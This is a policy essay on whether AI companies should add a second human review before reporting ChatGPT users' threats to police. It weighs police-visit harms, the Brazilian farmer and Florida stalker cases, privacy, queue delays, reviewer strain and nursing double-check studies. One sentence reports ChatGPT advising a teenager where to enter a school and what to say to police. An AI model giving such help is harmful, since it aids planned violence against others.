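OpenAI defended its reluctance to call the police by pointing to the distress that a police visit can cause a young person and their family. Such visits do sometimes go badly, though a company that would rather not make the call has an obvious motive to say so.

In June 2020, a police officer in Edmundston, New Brunswick, shot and killed Chantel Moore, 26, after going to check on her because someone was worried about her safety. He said she had come towards him with a knife, and prosecutors did not charge him. Deaths like hers are rare, but people in a mental health crisis face a higher risk. The Treatment Advocacy Center, an American campaign group, estimated in 2015 that people with untreated severe mental illness were 16 times as likely as other civilians to die in an encounter with police. The figure is rough because official records of police killings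 were badly incomplete.

Less violent encounters may also do harm. Amanda Geller and colleagues surveyed 1,261 young men in New York and reported in 2014 that those with more police contact, especially intrusive contact, had more symptoms of trauma and anxiety. The men described street stops rather than home visits, and a survey like this can't show whether the police contact or the symptoms came first. Still, if police visit a teenager at home because he wrote a violent short story, he could plausibly be shaken for a long time, and his parents may not believe that it was only a story.

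A company can reduce these risks and still make referrals. It can tell the police what it doesn't know, for example that nobody has confirmed a gun, and pass on signs of a mental health crisis so that the police can send someone trained to respond to one. A second reviewer could check the wording of the referral as well as the decision. But caveats may get lost when one agency passes the case to the next.

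OpenAI now has an option for teenagers that stops short of a police referral. When it bans a teenager over violent threats or acts, it notifies parents who have linked accounts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*. OpenAI developed the feature with Moonshot, a firm that works against online violence. Unlike a reviewer, a worried parent can look in a bedroom or lock up a gun. The feature doesn't help if the parent ignores the message or never linked the accounts, and it could make things worse if the parent is violent or is the intended victim. It suits cases in which reviewers are unsure about a teenager, but it is a poor substitute for a referral they would otherwise have made.

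### The farmer in Brazil

A referral can lead to an arrest, as it did for the Brazilian farmer. *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* (Diniz, 2026) reports that the referral reached police in the state of Espírito Santo on 16 June, through the justice ministry's cybercrime laboratory. Officers arrested the man on 19 June, believing he planned to kill his son the next day.

Investigators checked OpenAI's information themselves. According to O São Gonçalo's *Pai planejava matar o filho e enviava mensagens ao ChatGPT planejando crime*, they first identified the man, confirmed that he had a son, and asked a court for search and detention warrants. At his property they found four bottles of unidentified substances and a knotted rope. He had told ChatGPT that he offered someone 50,000 reais to kill him and the boy, and that the person refused because the victim was a child.

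The man denies that he meant to hurt his son. His defence lawyer, Pedro Paulo Pessi, says that everyone would go to prison if talking nonsense to an AI were a crime. A court released him after 54 days because the police had taken too long to finish their inquiry. Prosecutors had not charged him by then, and the investigation continued.

The police confirm that OpenAI sent them the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies. Rijo says the man's lawyer complained about this, but in the BBC report, which Prensa Libre republished as *Le dijo a ChatGPT que quería matar a su hijo*, the complaint comes from Maíra Fernandes, a criminal lawyer whom the article doesn't describe as representing him. She argues that investigators need the complete conversation, partly to see whether the chatbot only reacted to the man or influenced what he wrote. OpenAI refused to tell the BBC why it left the replies out.

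Fernandes is right about this. "I would use poison" means something different when it answers "How does your villain do it?" than when the user brings it up unprompted. In the Texas case, Mint reports that ChatGPT advised the teenager where to enter the school and what to say when the police arrived. Anyone who read only the teenager's messages would have misunderstood how the conversation developed.

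Tajaribe (2026), in *A inteligência artificial pode revelar crimes?*, adds a lawyer's concern about the chain of custody, the record of who handled a piece of evidence and whether they kept it intact. He argues that a chat can justify opening an investigation but would be unlikely to support a conviction by itself, since Brazilian law does not normally punish someone only for thinking about or planning a crime.

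None of this shows that OpenAI's referral was mistaken. The man had apparently named a victim, a method and a rough date, which would meet even a strict reading of "imminent and credible". A competent second team would probably have agreed to report him. The courts and police were responsible for the length of his detention, but a company should account for the risk of a long detention when it sets its threshold. Under the earlier formula, if the likely consequences for a harmless user are twice as bad in some country, a threshold of 1 percent rises to about 2 percent there.

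### The stalker in Florida

In another case, police could check what the user told ChatGPT against what he had sent his victim. Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old analyst at Goldman Sachs, began writing to ChatGPT about his former girlfriend after she left him in March 2026. In one message he wrote "I'm gonna kill her by the end of this month," according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Analyst Sentenced After OpenAI Reported His ChatGPT Plans To Murder*. In others he described waiting outside her gym with flowers and a gun, and shooting her if she turned him down.

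OpenAI reported Zhou to the FBI. NDTV's *Ex-Goldman Sachs Analyst Told ChatGPT He Wanted To Kill His Ex-Girlfriend* says the FBI contacted the local sheriff's office six days before his arrest on 29 May and supplied two months of his chats. Deputies then visited his ex-girlfriend to check that she was safe. She had kept screenshots of threatening messages he sent from new numbers after she blocked him. He had also sent her photographs of guns, zip ties and latex gloves. In August he pleaded guilty to aggravated stalking, written threats to kill and illegal use of a communications device. The judge gave him eight years' probation without entering a conviction.

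The woman had been afraid of how Zhou would react and had not reported him at first. Without the referral, the police might not have learned about him until he did something worse. No one can know whether he would have attacked her, and his lawyer told the court that he owned no firearms, according to La Nación's *OpenAI alertó al FBI por un hombre de Florida que usó ChatGPT*. But the referral was useful either way, because he was already stalking her, which is a crime.

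One employee read Zhou's messages before OpenAI contacted the FBI, according to the Ukrainian site bzh.life, citing the German tabloid *Bild*. The sourcing is thin, but if the report is correct, a single reviewer was enough in this case and a compulsory second review would only have added delay.

### More readers for private conversations

People tell chatbots about affairs, illnesses and thoughts they would not share with a friend. A user who accepts that software scans those messages may still mind a stranger reading them, and a second review adds at least one more person who reads them. It also tends to expose more of the conversation, because a blind reviewer needs the full history, not just the passages that alarmed the first reviewer.

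Civil-liberties groups raised a broader objection in 2021, when Apple planned to check photos on iPhones against known images of child abuse before users uploaded them to iCloud. Apple employees would have looked at an account only after a number of matches. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, argued that governments would push Apple to search for other material once the system existed. Apple dropped the plan the following year. By the same reasoning, a government could ask a team that looks for school shooters to look for protesters or undocumented migrants as well.

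The scanning happens with or without a second team, which reads only what the software has already flagged. The team could protect users if it had the power to refuse cases outside a narrow written remit. The objection still has some force, because a company with more trained readers can handle more flags, and managers may then decide to flag more people.

In the United States, a second review may also weaken users' protection from police searches. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a federal appeals court ruled that police had needed a warrant to open email attachments that no Google employee had looked at. Investigators may repeat a private company's search without a warrant, but they may not go further. If courts treat chats the same way, police may be able to read, without a warrant, every extra conversation that a second reviewer opens and the company passes on.

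Companies can limit the exposure in several ways, though each makes the review a little harder:

- Software can replace names with consistent labels, so that the reviewer sees "Person A" throughout and can tell that an ex-girlfriend and a gym member are the same woman. It should leave in details that help to separate fact from fiction, such as the name of a real school.
- The company can log every conversation a reviewer opens and have someone outside the team check the log. This matters because insiders do abuse access. In 2010 Google dismissed an engineer, David Barksdale, after reports that he had spied on teenagers' accounts.
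- A small team means fewer people with access. But a team of four will struggle to cover nights and weekends, and each member will read more disturbing material.

The decision rule matters at least as much as these limits. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, adding a second reviewer for every case and a third for cases where the first two disagree would add about 1,100 readings and prevent about 42 of a single reviewer's mistaken referrals. That is roughly 26 extra readings by employees for each harmless person spared a police visit, and most people would probably accept this if the employees kept what they read confidential. If either reviewer can refer a user alone, the second reviewer adds 1,000 readings and about 47 *more* mistaken referrals, so users lose privacy to both the second reviewer and the police.

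### Whether users confide less

If people expect their conversations with a chatbot to reach the police, some will stop confiding in it. A man frightened by his own violent thoughts may not mention them to a chatbot that might have persuaded him to see a doctor, and the company would also lose its chance to notice him.

The closest evidence comes from other fields. Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects dropped sharply after Edward Snowden's leaks about government surveillance in June 2013. Interest in the news also changes from month to month, so the leaks may not explain the whole drop.

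Psychotherapy is a closer comparison. Many American states adopted a duty to warn after the California case cited by Mark Stacey, one of the plaintiffs suing OpenAI. In 2014, the economist Griffin Edwards compared states over time and estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn potential victims had increased homicides by about 5 percent. Patients may have stopped confiding, or therapists may have avoided asking about violence or treating dangerous people. Homicide rates differ between states for many reasons, so one study shouldn't carry much weight, but this result suggests that more warnings may not always save lives.

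This is a better argument against lowering the referral threshold than against a second review. A user who is deterred by one employee reading his messages probably won't care much whether there are two. He is more likely to hear about arrests than about internal procedures, and the farmer's arrest and Zhou's both made international news. A second team would discourage users mainly if it led to many more referrals. It might even reassure people if they could see that it stopped bad referrals, though it is hard to publicise police visits that were prevented.

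### A two-day review of a threat dated tomorrow

Suppose a second team reads five cases a day in the order they arrive, and ten are waiting on Monday morning when a new one comes in. In the new case, a user has written that he will attack his former office on Tuesday. The team spends Monday and Tuesday on the ten earlier cases and opens his on Wednesday, the day after the planned attack.

A priority rule fixes this with little delay to the other cases. If the team reads the urgent case first, each of the ten others moves back one place, and two of them wait until the next day.

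The rule stops working when reviewers mark too many cases urgent. Suppose five new cases arrive each day and one is urgent. The team handles that one at once and has time for four others, so an ordinary case with ten ahead of it waits two and a half days. If nervous reviewers mark four of the five as urgent, the team has time for only one ordinary case a day, and the wait grows to ten days. The user who was fired and asked about car parks and rifles would be in the ordinary queue, because he never mentioned a date. The company could move any case to the front after, say, three days, and check whether the cases marked urgent had a reason to be.

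Spare capacity helps too. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, where cases arrive at random and take varying amounts of time, the average time from arrival to decision is

*T* = 1 / (*c* − *a*),

where *c* is the number of cases the team can handle per day and *a* is the number that arrive. With room for five cases a day, a team that receives four takes one day on average. At 4.5 cases it takes two days, and at 4.9 it takes ten. A manager who tries to keep expensive specialists busy all the time will therefore get very slow reviews. Meta's backlogs in cross-check show that a large company can let this happen.

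The Brazilian case left very little time for a second review. The state police arrested the farmer three days after receiving the tip and one day before the supposed date of the attack. If a second review at OpenAI had held the referral back for two days and everything else had taken as long, the police would have reached him on 21 June, the day after that date.

However, a review causes this delay only if the company holds back a referral that the first team wanted to make. If the first team decided against a referral, even a slow review delays nothing, because no call to the police was planned. Companies can therefore hold back only the less urgent referrals, for a short time, and review decisions not to refer as fast as staffing allows. Calling the police before the review in urgent cases does take some protection away from harmless users, since the second team will spot a mistake only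 after officers have set out.

### The strain on reviewers

Content moderators often suffer from what they read and watch. Ruth Spence and colleagues surveyed 213 commercial moderators and reported in 2024 that more than a quarter had moderate to severe psychological distress. Those who saw disturbing content more often reported more distress and more secondary trauma (symptoms that come from exposure to other people's suffering), though supportive colleagues seemed to weaken the link. In Kenya, a doctor diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 former Facebook moderators, but they were suing Meta and a contractor, so they are not a representative sample.

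Chat reviewers see more text and probably less graphic video than these moderators, which may make the work easier to bear. But they also have to judge whether a particular person will kill someone, and they may learn the victims' names from the news if they get it wrong.

A second team sees a higher proportion of disturbing material, since the ordinary cases have already been filtered out. The usual protections are time limits, rotation to other work and access to counselling. Software could also blur images until a reviewer chooses to see them. Giving reviewers a summary would spare them more, but the review would no longer be blind. Rotation also leaves reviewers with less experience, because they judge threats for only a few months at a time. A company that can't look after a second team properly should probably send it fewer cases instead of asking the same few people to read everything.

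### Leaving it to the other reviewer

Two reviewers may each work less carefully because the other is reviewing the same decision. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. In a 1968 experiment, John Darley and Bibb Latané had students listen over an intercom as another participant appeared to have a seizure. Before the seizure ended, 85 percent of those who thought they were the only listener went for help, compared with 31 percent of those who thought four others were listening.

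A closer equivalent is the rule in many hospitals that two nurses must check certain medicines before a patient gets them. In 2020, Alain Koyama and colleagues reviewed 13 studies of the practice and found too little good evidence that it leads to fewer errors than a single check.

A large observational study published in 2021 suggests why. Johanna Westbrook and colleagues watched 298 nurses at an Australian children's hospital give 5,140 doses, of which 3,563 required a double check. In 92.5 percent of those cases the check was "primed", meaning the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, for instance by saying the dose aloud and asking her to confirm it. Only 1 percent of the required checks were truly independent. Overall, the required double checks were not clearly associated with fewer errors.

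For another 1,577 doses the rules did not require a second check, but nurses chose to do one about a quarter of the time. The odds of an error were about 29 percent lower when they did. Perhaps nurses asked for help when they had a real doubt, and their colleagues then paid attention. That would favour a deliberation trigger over a rule that sends every case to a second reader. But the nurses who chose a second check may have been more careful anyway, and an observational study can't rule this out.

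A randomised trial found more benefit from double-checking. In 2018, Amy Douglass and colleagues had 43 pairs of nurses treat a simulated patient and planted two medication errors. When one nurse did the checking, 9 percent caught a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight, compared with 33 percent when two did. For a wrong vial, the figures were 54 and 100 percent. A second person clearly helped, at least among nurses who knew they were in a simulation, but two thirds of the pairs who double-checked still missed the wrong dose.

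An AI company should expect a similar drop in care if its second review becomes routine. A tired first reviewer could enter 60 percent confidence on every difficult case and leave the thinking to the second team, which might assume he had already looked for anything serious. This is harder if each must record an answer and a reason before seeing the other's. The company could also add invented threats to both queues and tell each reviewer which ones they missed.
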